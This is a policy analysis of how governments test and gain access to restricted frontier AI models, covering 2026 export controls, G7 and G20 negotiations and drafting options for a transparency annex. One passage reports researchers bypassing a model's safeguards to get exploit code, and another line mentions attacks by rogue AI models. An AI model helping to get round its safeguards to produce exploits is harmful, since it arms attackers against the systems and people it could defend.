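> A developer should give at least two qualified evaluators the access they need to test each safety claim it makes about a frontier model. Someone other than the developer should choose one of these evaluators. Access should begin before high-risk internal use and continue after release. The developer may require redactions only to protect personal data, security, public safety or a specified trade secret. Evaluators may publish their findings within 30 business days, along with a list of the requests the developer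 refused. Either side may take a dispute to an independent panel, which should decide within 10 business days.

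## Which countries may test and use restricted models

Even when a developer invites an outside evaluator, its home government may refuse access. This rarely came up before 2026 because the US government aimed its export controls at the chips and tools behind AI rather than at foreigners' use of the models, as LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* notes. Developers then built models that are very good at finding flaws in software, which can help a hospital repair its systems before an attacker gets in but can also help the attacker. Foreign governments wanted these models for defence, and the US government wanted to decide who got them.

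### The June export controls

Anthropic previewed its Mythos model in April 2026 and offered it only to organisations it had vetted, through its Project Glasswing programme. According to The Straits Times' *G-7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access to cutting-edge US AI models*, the vetted organisations included health, communications, power and water organisations in more than 15 countries. On 9 June the company released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to Glasswing partners.

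Three days later the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as it announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

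The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces it to a report by Amazon researchers, who bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic tried the same tasks on other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the exploit code, including Kimi K2.7 from China's Moonshot AI. Anthropic had a strong interest in that result. If it is right, though, the controls kept very little from attackers while taking a defensive tool away from allies.

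Washington relaxed the order on 26 June, exempting "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, and Anthropic restored that model to a set of US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. On 30 June Washington lifted the controls on both models, and Fable returned worldwide the next day. By then Anthropic had added a filter that, by its own figures, blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, and had promised the US government early access to future models and their safeguards. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, first released its GPT-5.6 model only to partners the administration had approved.

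The legal basis for these controls remains doubtful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the department treated remote use of a model as an export. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had taken the opposite view of software used over the internet. Congress is considering a bill to give the department this power, which suggests that the department may not have it yet. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has also sued. If the department is right, a foreign testing institute may need a US licence to examine an American model online, even at the developer's invitation. A company's promise of access would then be worth little unless its government also promised access.

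Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticises the policy as too volatile to improve security. The policy may keep changing, because the Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit, according to Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026).

### The "trusted partners" idea at Evian

The G7 leaders met in Evian from 15 to 17 June, while both models were still off. At the opening dinner, representatives of several countries discussed wider access with the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Diplomats told Reuters that the plan was to let selected "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, use advanced American models.

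Macron argued that denying such models to allies was itself dangerous because they had energy, water and health networks to protect, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* (2026). Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, said the two sides of the Atlantic had shared interests because their financial systems are connected, The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* reports. CEPA's *US AI Export Controls Cause Furor* raises the objection that access would become a privilege for Washington to grant or remove, and that allies would scramble to be included.

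The summit's economic statement, *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (G7, 2026), didn't include the idea. It asked finance ministers to discuss the risks of frontier AI and an expert group to share more information on cybersecurity. *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026) reports that the leaders agreed elsewhere on "impartial evaluations and common standards" for assessing models, and that Macron expected progress on access within weeks. By early December, however, the G7 was not publicly known to have launched a scheme, listed partners or set criteria for joining.

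Partners have had to negotiate access one by one. Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May. The two then argued over the type and scope of access for months, a period that included the US restrictions. ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September but did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). Some Indian agencies and companies also received Mythos, according to unnamed sources in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026).

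Membership of a US-led alliance has not guaranteed access either. In December 2025, the United States founded Pax Silica, a State Department initiative to secure AI supply chains, with Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. Germany and the EU signed on in June 2026, according to GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), the same month Washington cut off their access to Fable and Mythos.

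In November the United States signed the San Francisco Declaration with nine Pax Silica partners: the UK, Japan, South Korea, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The signatories promised to work together against theft and smuggling of sensitive AI technology, and to protect the ports, energy and computer networks that AI depends on. VOA's account (2026) mentions no right for them to test or use restricted models. An Emirati official, Omran Sharaf, had told Axios in the summer that trusted partners should help set the controls, so that all of them apply similar standards and nobody has to accept rules imposed from outside.

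### How Britain lost early access and got it back

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had more to lose than most from limits on access, because it tests leading American models before their release. It helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the June launch. In September, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration had told OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models until US authorities considered them secure. According to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which summarises the British and American press, the administration's reason was that the developers are American and the United States should be the first to check their systems.

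The reported dates don't quite match. Kommersant says that the request came in late September and that Anthropic restricted AISI's access to Mythos 5.1 afterwards. But Business Standard had already reported on 10 September that AISI did not have that version. Either the administration asked earlier than these accounts suggest, or Anthropic withheld the model before anyone asked.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had dropped the request. Reuters' account, carried by the Business Times as *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, adds that neither Trump's spokespeople nor the two companies immediately commented. The best confirmation came the next day, when Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, announced that the institute could test the latest models before release. Asked how long this would last, he said that a country relying on someone else's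 technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. So Britain regained its access through lobbying and could lose it the same way.

### Five things a common text could offer

A common text could replace some of this bargaining with rules. The table lists the main options. Most governments have taken no public position on these clauses, so the last column is a judgement based on how they have behaved so far.

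| Option | Gain | Security objection | Likely to resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to test before release | Governments learn of a danger while the developer can still fix it | More people handle an unreleased model, perhaps without its safeguards | The United States, unless it tests first; China, for Chinese models |
| Shared test results | Many states learn from one test without touching the model | Detailed results can show attackers what to try | The United States and China, where results bear on military or intelligence work |
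| Mutual recognition of evaluations | One test replaces several, so release is quicker | A careless laboratory's approval would count everywhere | The EU, if it weakened EU law; the United States, if foreign findings could delay an American model |
| Tiered use for cyber defence | Hospitals, banks and power companies can repair flaws before an attack | A thief could steal a login, or a user could turn the model to attack | The United States, over who qualifies; states in the lowest tier |
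| Regional evaluation centres | Small states share staff and computers and test in their own languages | The least careful member could leak what the others protect | The United States and China, for restricted models |

Sharing test results is the easiest arrangement to agree on, because governments have done it before. SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST’s AI Safety Institute* reports that in 2024 Britain's institute tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and passed its results to its American counterpart. This didn't require a treaty. But the recipient has to trust the tester, and it learns only about what the tester thought to test.

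A right to test models before release would let a government assess them for itself. The American objection is about who tests first, and an agreement could accept that order. For example, the home country's institute could have ten days alone with the model and partner institutes the next ten, all before release. The process should restart for each new version with materially different abilities. Otherwise, a government may end up testing a model that its developer has already replaced, as ENISA did in September.

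Mutual recognition looks more threatening than it needs to because negotiators tend to confuse measuring what a model can do with deciding whether that is acceptable. Suppose Japan's institute finds that a model completes 12 of 40 simulated attacks. The EU could accept that figure without repeating the test and still decide for itself whether 12 is too many. This would respect the clear line a Commission spokesman described to Axios, that the EU's "sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation".

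The case for use in cyber defence rests on practical results. Narayan said two British government pilots with frontier AI had found more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that the average time to repair a flaw fell by about 47% in 2025 as AI scanning spread, though other changes may have contributed. It adds that defenders benefit only if their access is reliable. The June order took effect within hours, so a security team that had moved its checks to Mythos had no time to arrange a replacement. A clause on defensive use should therefore require a state to give notice and reasons before withdrawing access, with an exception for emergencies and a quick review afterwards. The United States would probably resist this clause most, since it limits a power Washington has just used.

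Regional centres would take the longest to build, and few states would trust a new centre with a restricted model. The centres could begin with models that anyone can download.

### The network of testing institutes

Governments could try some of this through an existing body. Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024: Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK, the US and the European Commission. China is not a member. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the name that the Paris Call uses. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names that year. The new name describes the members' joint work, which is mostly on methods of measurement.

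They have published the results of three joint exercises. In the first, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean specialists tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, several languages, and whether it made up facts when answering from a given text. This was a pilot to see whether different institutes could run the same tests and compare the results.

Singapore led the second joint test, which nine members completed for the Paris summit in February 2025. They tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Swahili, Telugu and Farsi, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports that safeguards held up differently across languages, and that an AI model used to grade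 the answers did not always agree with human graders. A government that accepts a safety test done only in English could therefore miss failures in the languages its citizens use.

The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cyberattacks. Because methods for testing agents were still new, the participants focused on how to run such tests rather than how dangerous the models were.

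None of this gives the network any power over a developer or a member. Its institutes get access to unreleased models through their own arrangements, such as the agreements OpenAI and Anthropic signed with the US institute in 2024, which were not legally binding (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). In September 2026 one founding member asked companies to withhold their models from another, and the network had no rule against it. Newer bilateral texts are not binding either. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* of 12 November sets out the two governments' plan to share testing practice between their institutes and states that it creates no rights or obligations.

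### Countries without a frontier developer

In a brief published on 22 November, the day before the Bridgetown summit, the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI advised these countries that they can instead use existing systems, run or adapt openly available models, or build their own. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) summarises the panel's argument that the gains frontier models bring to whole economies are still uncertain, and that a country can adapt a modest language model with rented computing power and local data. The panel considers data the most reusable investment and currently the least funded.

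This is good advice for a ministry that wants a tool for farmers in their own language, but it is weaker on security. The panel suggests that countries can avoid many AI risks this way, but it doesn't stop an attacker elsewhere from using a better model against a country's power grid. To defend itself, the country needs access to a strong defensive model, or at least prompt warnings from someone who has it. The regional pools of chips that participants at Bridgetown proposed in response to the demand for shared computing power have the same limit. A pool lets a country run and test models that it can download, but not those that developers keep on their own servers.

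China objects to exclusion. When a reporter asked about the San Francisco Declaration, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that the technology should benefit all humanity and that China opposed "closed, exclusive groupings", in VOA's paraphrase. She has a point about testing, because a flaw in a widely used model can hurt people outside the alliance that examined it. Bitter also thinks that excluding China weakens the G7's claim to speak for everyone. But the US controls these models in large part because it fears Chinese military use, and Mao's reported remarks included no offer to let foreigners test unreleased Chinese models. The two governments are discussing warnings and testing methods separately, and shared methods are probably as far as either will go for now. These would let each side test its own models in a way the other could understand.

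### What open-weight models change

Much of this diplomacy is unnecessary for a model whose trained parameters anyone can download. A university in Nairobi can test it without asking the developer or the US government, remove its safeguards to see how it behaves without them, and publish everything. Other laboratories can repeat the work on the same version. The network could run its first two exercises as it did because the models were open.

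Testing still costs money. The 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B take up 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, so a tester needs at least 11 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to hold the model. A regional pool would help with this cost.

Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published. Anthropic could switch Fable off worldwide in an evening because every copy ran on servers that it or its partners controlled. If it had published the weights on 9 June, the order of 12 June would have stopped further downloads from Anthropic but left every existing copy working. A later fix would reach only users who chose to install it, so attackers could keep using the unfixed version.

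This permanence also attracts governments that fear losing access, because foreign officials cannot withdraw a model that already runs on a government's own computers. It also limits the effect of controls on closed models once an open model can do the same work. GPPi notes that the US government may try to restrict American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, but such a rule would not bind companies or attackers in other countries.

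In a common text, countries should therefore ask for models to be tested before their weights are public. Developers could give institutes in at least two countries 30 days with the final version, including time to experiment with further training. Small developers and universities would reasonably object to the delay, so the duty should apply only to models at least as capable as the strongest open model already available.

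## Choosing a forum and negotiating through the G20

The forum where governments negotiate such clauses largely determines who signs and how much they promise. None of the forums now discussing frontier AI combines American and Chinese membership, a permanent staff and a practice of checking what members do, so a drafter has to decide which to give up.

### The candidate forums

| Forum | US and China | How it decides | Permanent staff | Follow-up | Speed |
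|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G20 | Both | Consensus | None | Depends on the next presidency | About a year for a text |
| G7 | US only | Consensus | None | Depends on the next presidency | Weeks to months |
| OECD | US only | Consensus | Yes, in Paris | Regular reports and peer reviews | One to two years |
| UN Global Dialogue and scientific panel | Both are UN members | No negotiated outcome; the chairs summarise | UN officials support both | A yearly meeting and a yearly report | Slow |
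| AI summit series | Both have attended | Each government decides whether to sign | None | Depends on the next host | Six to twelve months between summits |
| US–China channel | Only these two | Both must agree | None announced | Depends on the two leaders | Days in a crisis, otherwise open |
| Coalition of willing states | Neither so far | Those who agree sign | None | Depends on the sponsors | Weeks |

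The G20's advantage is its membership. Its 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union account for 85% of the world's GDP, according to *US does not invite IMF, World Bank heads to G20 summit* (2026). The G20 is a good place to get a short political commitment from both Washington and Beijing, but a poor one for working out technical details.

The G7 is better suited to a deal on access among American allies, such as the "trusted partners" plan, because fewer governments have to agree. The United States is due to chair it in 2027. The OECD is the best place to write definitions and collect reports, because its specialist staff stay when presidencies change. The G20 adopted OECD text in its 2019 AI Principles, so a drafter could use OECD text again.

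The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. The Dialogue is good for hearing from countries that the smaller forums leave out. The panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity and report each year on the evidence, without prescribing policy. When the Assembly appointed them in February 2026, 117 countries voted in favour, and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. The panel can give small countries facts that they lack the resources to gather themselves. However, the United States would probably object from the start to a text that relied heavily on the panel's findings.

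The AI summits bring company heads and governments together, so they suit promises that both have to keep. The US–China channel matters most in an emergency. If an agent built in one country gets into a hospital network in the other, a direct call will be faster than a report to a committee. But other governments won't learn what was said unless one of the two tells them.

A coalition can write the most demanding text because countries that dislike it don't have to sign. The drawback is that the countries with the leading developers may stay out, as they did with the Call for Control. The most workable approach is probably for a coalition and the OECD to write the technical text and for the G20 to adopt a shorter version that both the United States and China can accept.

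### How a G20 text is made

The G20 has no charter, headquarters or staff. The country holding each year's presidency sets the agenda, calls the meetings and usually writes the first drafts. Under Brazil's presidency in 2024, the G20 had 22 working groups. The United States has cut them to four, on deregulation, energy, innovation and trade, according to NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda*. AI belongs to the innovation group, and a proposal outside that group's brief may never reach a negotiator.

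A text normally goes through four stages:

1. Officials in the working group discuss the presidency's draft and put the words they dispute in brackets.
2. Ministers settle the remaining disputes and adopt a statement, sometimes with annexes.
3. Sherpas, the leaders' personal envoys, turn the year's results into a draft declaration.
4. Leaders adopt the declaration at the summit. They can attach the ministers' text as an annex or just refer to it.

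The verb in that reference determines how strongly leaders back the text. If they "endorse" it, they give it their own authority. "Welcome" is weaker, and "take note" commits them to almost nothing. Negotiators who can't agree on the content sometimes settle for a weaker verb.

The G20 adopts texts by consensus, not by vote, so any of its 21 members can block one. Suppose 20 members accept a clause saying that developers should publish test results, and one refuses. The negotiators can weaken the clause by adding "where appropriate", delete it, or give up on a joint text.

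The veto only helps members that take part in the negotiations. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit in November 2025, and the other members adopted a declaration with language on climate change that Washington had opposed. Dawn's *G20 nations adopt declaration without US input* reports that envoys drew up the draft without the Americans, and that South Africa then refused to renegotiate it. Adopting a text on frontier AI without the United States would achieve little, because the US government has the most power over the leading developers.

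When consensus fails, the host can issue a chair's statement, which it writes on its own authority and which binds nobody else. A presidency statement that most members support is a middle option. The G20 finance ministers issued one at their meeting around the start of September, with the support of every participating member except China, according to iDNES.cz's *Washington doporučil zemím G20 další cla. Zúčastnili se i Musk a Zuckerberg*. MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) adds that China objected to passages on trade imbalances and debt. Such a statement is useful to a drafter because it keeps the full wording and shows who rejected it, but the next presidency can ignore it.

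### The Carolina Principles

The innovation ministers met the same week in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. On 1 September a White House official said that Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*). The next day Howard Lutnick announced that all G20 members had endorsed the Carolina Principles and said that this had taken an "enormous amount of work".

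The phrase "all members" needs a qualification, because the principles are in the name of the G20 ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill". That wording probably allows for the absence of South Africa, a member that the United States has excluded from this year's G20.

*The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) groups 24 aims under research, bringing products to market, and adoption. All 24 follow the words "We aim to". The ministers want to fund basic research, simplify grants and permits, and set up regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials with some rules suspended. They also want regulators to weigh the losses from delaying a useful product.

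The adopted principles call on governments to use existing sector rules where appropriate and to limit new rules to gaps that existing law can't fill. They don't include a sentence urging governments to avoid creating new AI regulators, although Business Standard reports that they urge this and the headline of TechRepublic's *G20 Backs U.S. Push to Avoid New AI Regulators* suggests the same. A government could set up an AI regulator, say that it fills a gap, and still be within the text. Perhaps other members got the American demand removed, or perhaps journalists reported the demand as if it had been adopted. Either way, the principles leave more room for an annex on frontier models than the coverage suggests.

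The ministers mention transparency three times, in connection with research funding, public procurement and the regulatory process, all of which concern what governments do. The ministers ask nothing of the companies that build models, whether on test results, safeguards or incidents.

The ministers present testing mainly as a way to get products to market. They want trials in realistic settings, with the results used to improve regulation. They do not mention independent evaluators or pre-release tests of a model's dangerous abilities.

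The standards section of a separate document, the G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement, encourages members to "promote access to secure and trustworthy AI models" and to "advance measurement science for AI". The ministers don't explain whether "access" means ordinary sales, a government's use of a restricted model, or cheaper models for poorer countries. It is surprising that the United States signed this less than three months after it had cut foreigners off from Fable and Mythos. The wording on access is also the best basis the ministers left for a text on frontier models, because nobody can establish that a model is "secure and trustworthy" without testing it.

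The AI Prosperity Objectives, which the G20 ministers adopted alongside the principles, deal with skills. The nine objectives cover AI courses, apprenticeships, retraining and careers, and companies and research institutions can support them voluntarily through an AI Prosperity Compact. The ministers encourage members to share information about workforce development and AI adoption. They also want clear communication about the use of AI at work, which could include a factory telling its staff which tasks it is automating. None of the nine objectives covers the disclosure of failed safety tests by developers.

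### Why China, Russia and the EU could agree

The governments did not publish detailed reasons for agreeing, so their reasons have to be inferred from the wording. The ministers call on members to make their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technology. That suits China and Russia, which don't want outsiders to judge how they control AI at home. China can also cite the sentence on access to models to support its complaint that American companies withhold their best ones.

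The EU got familiar vocabulary in the ministerial statement, which refers to "risk-based" approaches, "human-centric" innovation, data protection and fundamental freedoms. The EU can present its AI Act as an existing legal framework, or as a law that fills a gap, without changing it. The United States got a text that favours sector rules and treats delay as harmful. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, argued that governments should not treat every new technology as an unprecedented policy problem, and the principles reflect this view throughout.

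The agreement did not require any of these governments to change its conduct, so it is weak evidence that the G20 could agree on a duty for developers. It does suggest that AI is not too sensitive a subject for a joint text, even in a week when China refused to join one on trade imbalances.

Three people at the meeting wanted more international coordination. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, pointed to the recent attacks by rogue AI models and said that governments should prepare for such risks together, though she admitted that agreement among so many countries was hard. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI both raised the need for international standards and oversight, particularly against cyberattacks, according to InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026). Altman also backed the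 administration's call for a hands-off approach, Business Standard reports. His two positions are compatible if he wants common standards without new regulators, but governments on either side of the oversight debate could easily quote him in support.

The adopted texts don't reflect these requests in any specific way. The closest they come is an aim to promote voluntary international cooperation.

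### The failure in Atlanta

Two months later, the G20 foreign ministers met in Atlanta on 30 and 31 October but could not agree on any joint text. The United States ended the meeting with a chair's statement. EconoTimes' *G20 Ministers End Atlanta Talks Without Consensus on Several Security Issues* (2026), which relies on AP, confirms that there was no joint communiqué.

Secretary of State Marco Rubio blamed the lack of consensus on wars whose participants were at the meeting. The fullest account is The Rio Times' *G20 Heads to Miami Without a Consensus*, but an automated newsroom produced it, so its details deserve some caution. It reports that the American statement kept to subjects that most members share, such as supply chains, energy security and civil nuclear technology. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, also objected to Poland's presence as a guest.

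The Chapel Hill meeting had an easier subject and more modest aims. This is a reason to keep an annex on frontier models with the innovation ministers. A clause on military AI or sanctions would bring in the foreign ministers and their disputes.

### Where the Miami summit stands

The leaders meet on 14 and 15 December at Trump's golf resort in Doral, near Miami. Rubio expects 34 countries, including 12 to 14 observers. The United States has not invited the heads of the IMF and the World Bank, who regularly attend. Menéndez's *Cumbre del G20 en Doral* reports that South Africa, a founding member, is also left out. EconoTimes' *Trump Says Putin Not Expected to Attend Miami G20* (2026) reports that Trump does not expect Vladimir Putin to come, but Russia will still take part in the negotiations through its sherpa.

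Kommersant's *На пути к саммиту G20 все идет по плану* (2026) reports that the sherpas discussed a draft declaration at their third meeting, in Washington in early October. On 4 December Marat Berdyev, the Russian foreign ministry's ambassador for the G20, described the draft as advanced but said that members still disagreed on trade, according to Vesti.ru's *Посол Бердыев заявил о разногласиях по итоговой декларации саммита G20*. The United States wants to revise world trade rules in a way that would legitimise its tariffs, and other members object. *США хотят узаконить тарифные войны Трампа на саммите G20* (Oskolkova, 2026) dates the last round of talks to 11 and 12 December. Both accounts of the trade dispute are Russian and rest on one diplomat's interview, so they may overstate Russia's part in resolving it.

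The leaders are supposed to formally adopt the Carolina Principles. If they agree on a declaration, they will probably endorse the principles in a sentence or an annex. If disputes over trade block the declaration, they could still adopt the principles separately, since no member has publicly withdrawn its support. A new annex on frontier models has almost no chance in Miami, because there is no sign that any government has proposed one and only two days of talks remain.

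The summit may matter more for AI because Trump and Xi Jinping expect to meet there. As early as July, sources in *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (Patrick, 2026) said such a meeting would suit the summit well.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Presidents Trump and Xi have met three times this year, in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November. In September they agreed to open a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The US government describes it as a way for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. They also agreed to hold regular talks, which the White House calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" after Trump's preferred term for AI. The White House said the Dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue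 amid AI tensions*, 2026), but it is unclear whether it has.

The Shenzhen talks led to two further announcements about AI. Trump told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content, timing or application. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same day that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that neither side should launch a major military operation without a person involved (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

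The Chinese account is more general. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), published by the state-run newspaper Global Times, reports that Xi called for better coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control. The article does not use Trump's word "guardrails" or repeat Bessent's specific promise about military operations. The two sides may have agreed on more than they published, but outsiders cannot rely on unpublished commitments.

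Such arrangements can take months to set up. The two governments agreed in May on a Board of Trade, which held its first meeting by video on 13 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. On the same timetable, an AI dialogue agreed in September would begin in March 2027. The United States also tightened restrictions on China's remote access to advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, which is unlikely to have made Chinese officials more willing to discuss what their developers are building.

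EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the day Trump met Xi, he also told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting that he opposed global regulation that might constrain AI. The most likely explanation is that he accepts limits negotiated with China but rejects limits that many countries set together. In that case, a G20 text would have a better chance if it built on something Washington and Beijing had already agreed.

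### Analysis: a route for a transparency and access annex

What follows is a judgement about what might work, based on the members' public positions. No government is known to have proposed this plan.

#### Sponsor and entry point

Britain is the obvious sponsor because it holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and will host the leaders in Manchester on 27 and 28 November. It also has one of the most experienced AI testing institutes. It has not signed the Call for Control, so Washington can't dismiss a British draft as the Call under a new name. But an official familiar with Britain's plans expects debt and international finance to be among its priorities. Britain has also only just regained access to American models, so it may hesitate to start an argument with Washington.

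Two co-sponsors would therefore help. South Korea builds leading models and is due to take over the G20 presidency in 2028, so it could oversee the follow-up. India's co-sponsorship would show that the text isn't a project of rich countries.

A sponsor should start from the ministers' own sentence about secure and trustworthy models. In the same passage, the ministers affirm that consumers will decide, through competition, which models suit them best. Consumers can't do this if every developer describes its tests differently, so the sponsor can present a common format for test results as a way to help the market. The American delegation would find this argument much harder to reject than one about catastrophic risk.

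The annex should leave out any right for states to use restricted models, because a dispute with the United States over it could prevent agreement on the clauses about disclosure and evaluators. The G7 or bilateral talks are better places to negotiate that right.

#### Objections and trades

| Member | Likely objection | What might win its consent |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Global regulation; foreign tests that delay American products | No new body; voluntary use; American institutes test American models first |
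| China | Rules written by US allies; outsiders inspecting Chinese models | Each country tests its own models by shared methods; every member sees the summaries |
| European Union | Anything that weakens the AI Act | A statement that members may require more |
| India and members without a leading developer | Attention to risk crowds out access to computing power and models | Tests in their languages; shared results; computing credits for their researchers |
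| Russia | Outside scrutiny; exclusion from shared results | Respect for national sovereignty; access to the published summaries |

The evidence behind these entries varies. The American and European positions are well documented. NDTV Profit expects India to press for models and computing power that the Global South can use. The entry on Russia is mostly a guess. Russia might also withhold consent to get something unrelated, such as a change to the passage on trade.

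The sponsors give up little in three of the concessions, because the G20 could hardly run a new AI body anyway, the EU already has its own law, and the published summaries would be open to everyone. They give up more in the concession to China. If each country tests its own models, other members have to trust the results, and a government might protect a favored domestic company. The sponsors could ask that two qualified laboratories test each model, at least one of them independent of the government. China might refuse, but a common testing method would still be useful because outsiders could repeat the tests on China's many open-weight models.

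India will want more than test summaries. Computing credits are the most useful thing to offer because they let its researchers run tests themselves, but someone has to pay for them. If the sponsors can't name a donor before the negotiations, they shouldn't offer the credits, because failing to deliver them would lose India's support when the sponsors need it most.

#### Timetable

The sponsors could begin with one sentence for Miami:

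> We ask our ministers to report in 2027 on common methods for measuring the capabilities and risks of advanced AI models.

The sentence builds on the measurement science that ministers endorsed in September and creates no duty for any company. It may still fail because the sherpas will be busy with trade and any late addition tends to prompt requests for others. Britain can start the same work as part of its own programme even if the sentence is left out.

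In early 2027, Britain would keep a working group on technology and ask the OECD and the network of testing institutes to draft a reporting format. This would use the OECD's staff and the institutes' experience while leaving the decision to the G20, which includes China. Chinese officials should see the draft early, because China belongs to neither the OECD nor the network. Ministers could negotiate the annex in the summer, leaving the sherpas the autumn to defend it before the Manchester summit.

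#### Fallback wording

The sponsors should agree among themselves in advance on how far they will retreat. The full version might read:

> Members expect developers of frontier models to publish each model's capabilities, limitations, known risks and main test results by the time of release. Developers should give qualified independent evaluators the access they need to check these claims. Members will apply this through their own laws and institutions, and may require more.

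If the United States or China rejects expectations for companies, the sponsors can move the promise to governments:

> Members will exchange methods and non-sensitive results from tests of frontier models, voluntarily and in a common format. They invite developers to use this format for their own results.

This version drops the clause on evaluators, which is a serious loss. It would still give many governments their first regular view of other countries' tests, and developers that sell in several markets would have a reason to adopt the format.

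If one member blocks that too, Britain can issue a chair's statement:

> Most members supported common reporting on frontier models. The members named below will use the attached format from January 2028 and invite others to join.

A summary that names the governments backing the principles would be stronger than an ordinary one, because those governments would be making the promise themselves. It would work like a coalition text published through the G20. The sponsors should prefer it to a unanimous sentence saying that developers should be transparent "where appropriate", because companies could cite that sentence as proof that they already do enough.

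The sponsors also need to decide when to stop negotiating. If the United States and China have both rejected the exchange of test results by September 2027, two more months of talks will probably weaken the text without persuading either country. Britain could instead use those months to collect signatures for the chair's statement, and South Korea could reopen the question in 2028 with a year of published results from the countries that signed.

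## What became of earlier declarations by governments

Governments have been signing joint texts on AI transparency since 2019, so anyone drafting a new G20 annex has a record to consult. Most of these texts attracted many signatories but were imprecise and did little to check compliance. There is much less evidence on whether they changed anyone's conduct.

### The principles of 2019

OECD ministers adopted the organisation's AI Principles on 22 May 2019. Eighteen days later, the G20's trade and digital ministers attached almost the same principles to their own statement. The transparency clause in the G20 (2019) version applies to "AI Actors", the people and organisations that develop, deploy or operate AI. They "should commit to transparency and responsible disclosure regarding AI systems" and give "meaningful information, appropriate to the context", so that people know when they are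 dealing with an AI system and can challenge a decision that harms them.

This clause is useful to a bank customer who wants to know why a program refused her a loan, but it offers little to someone who wants to know whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. The next clause, on safety, is more relevant to the second question. In it, the ministers asked AI actors to keep datasets, processes and decisions traceable so that they can answer inquiries. An evaluator would need such records, but the ministers didn't specify who may inquire.

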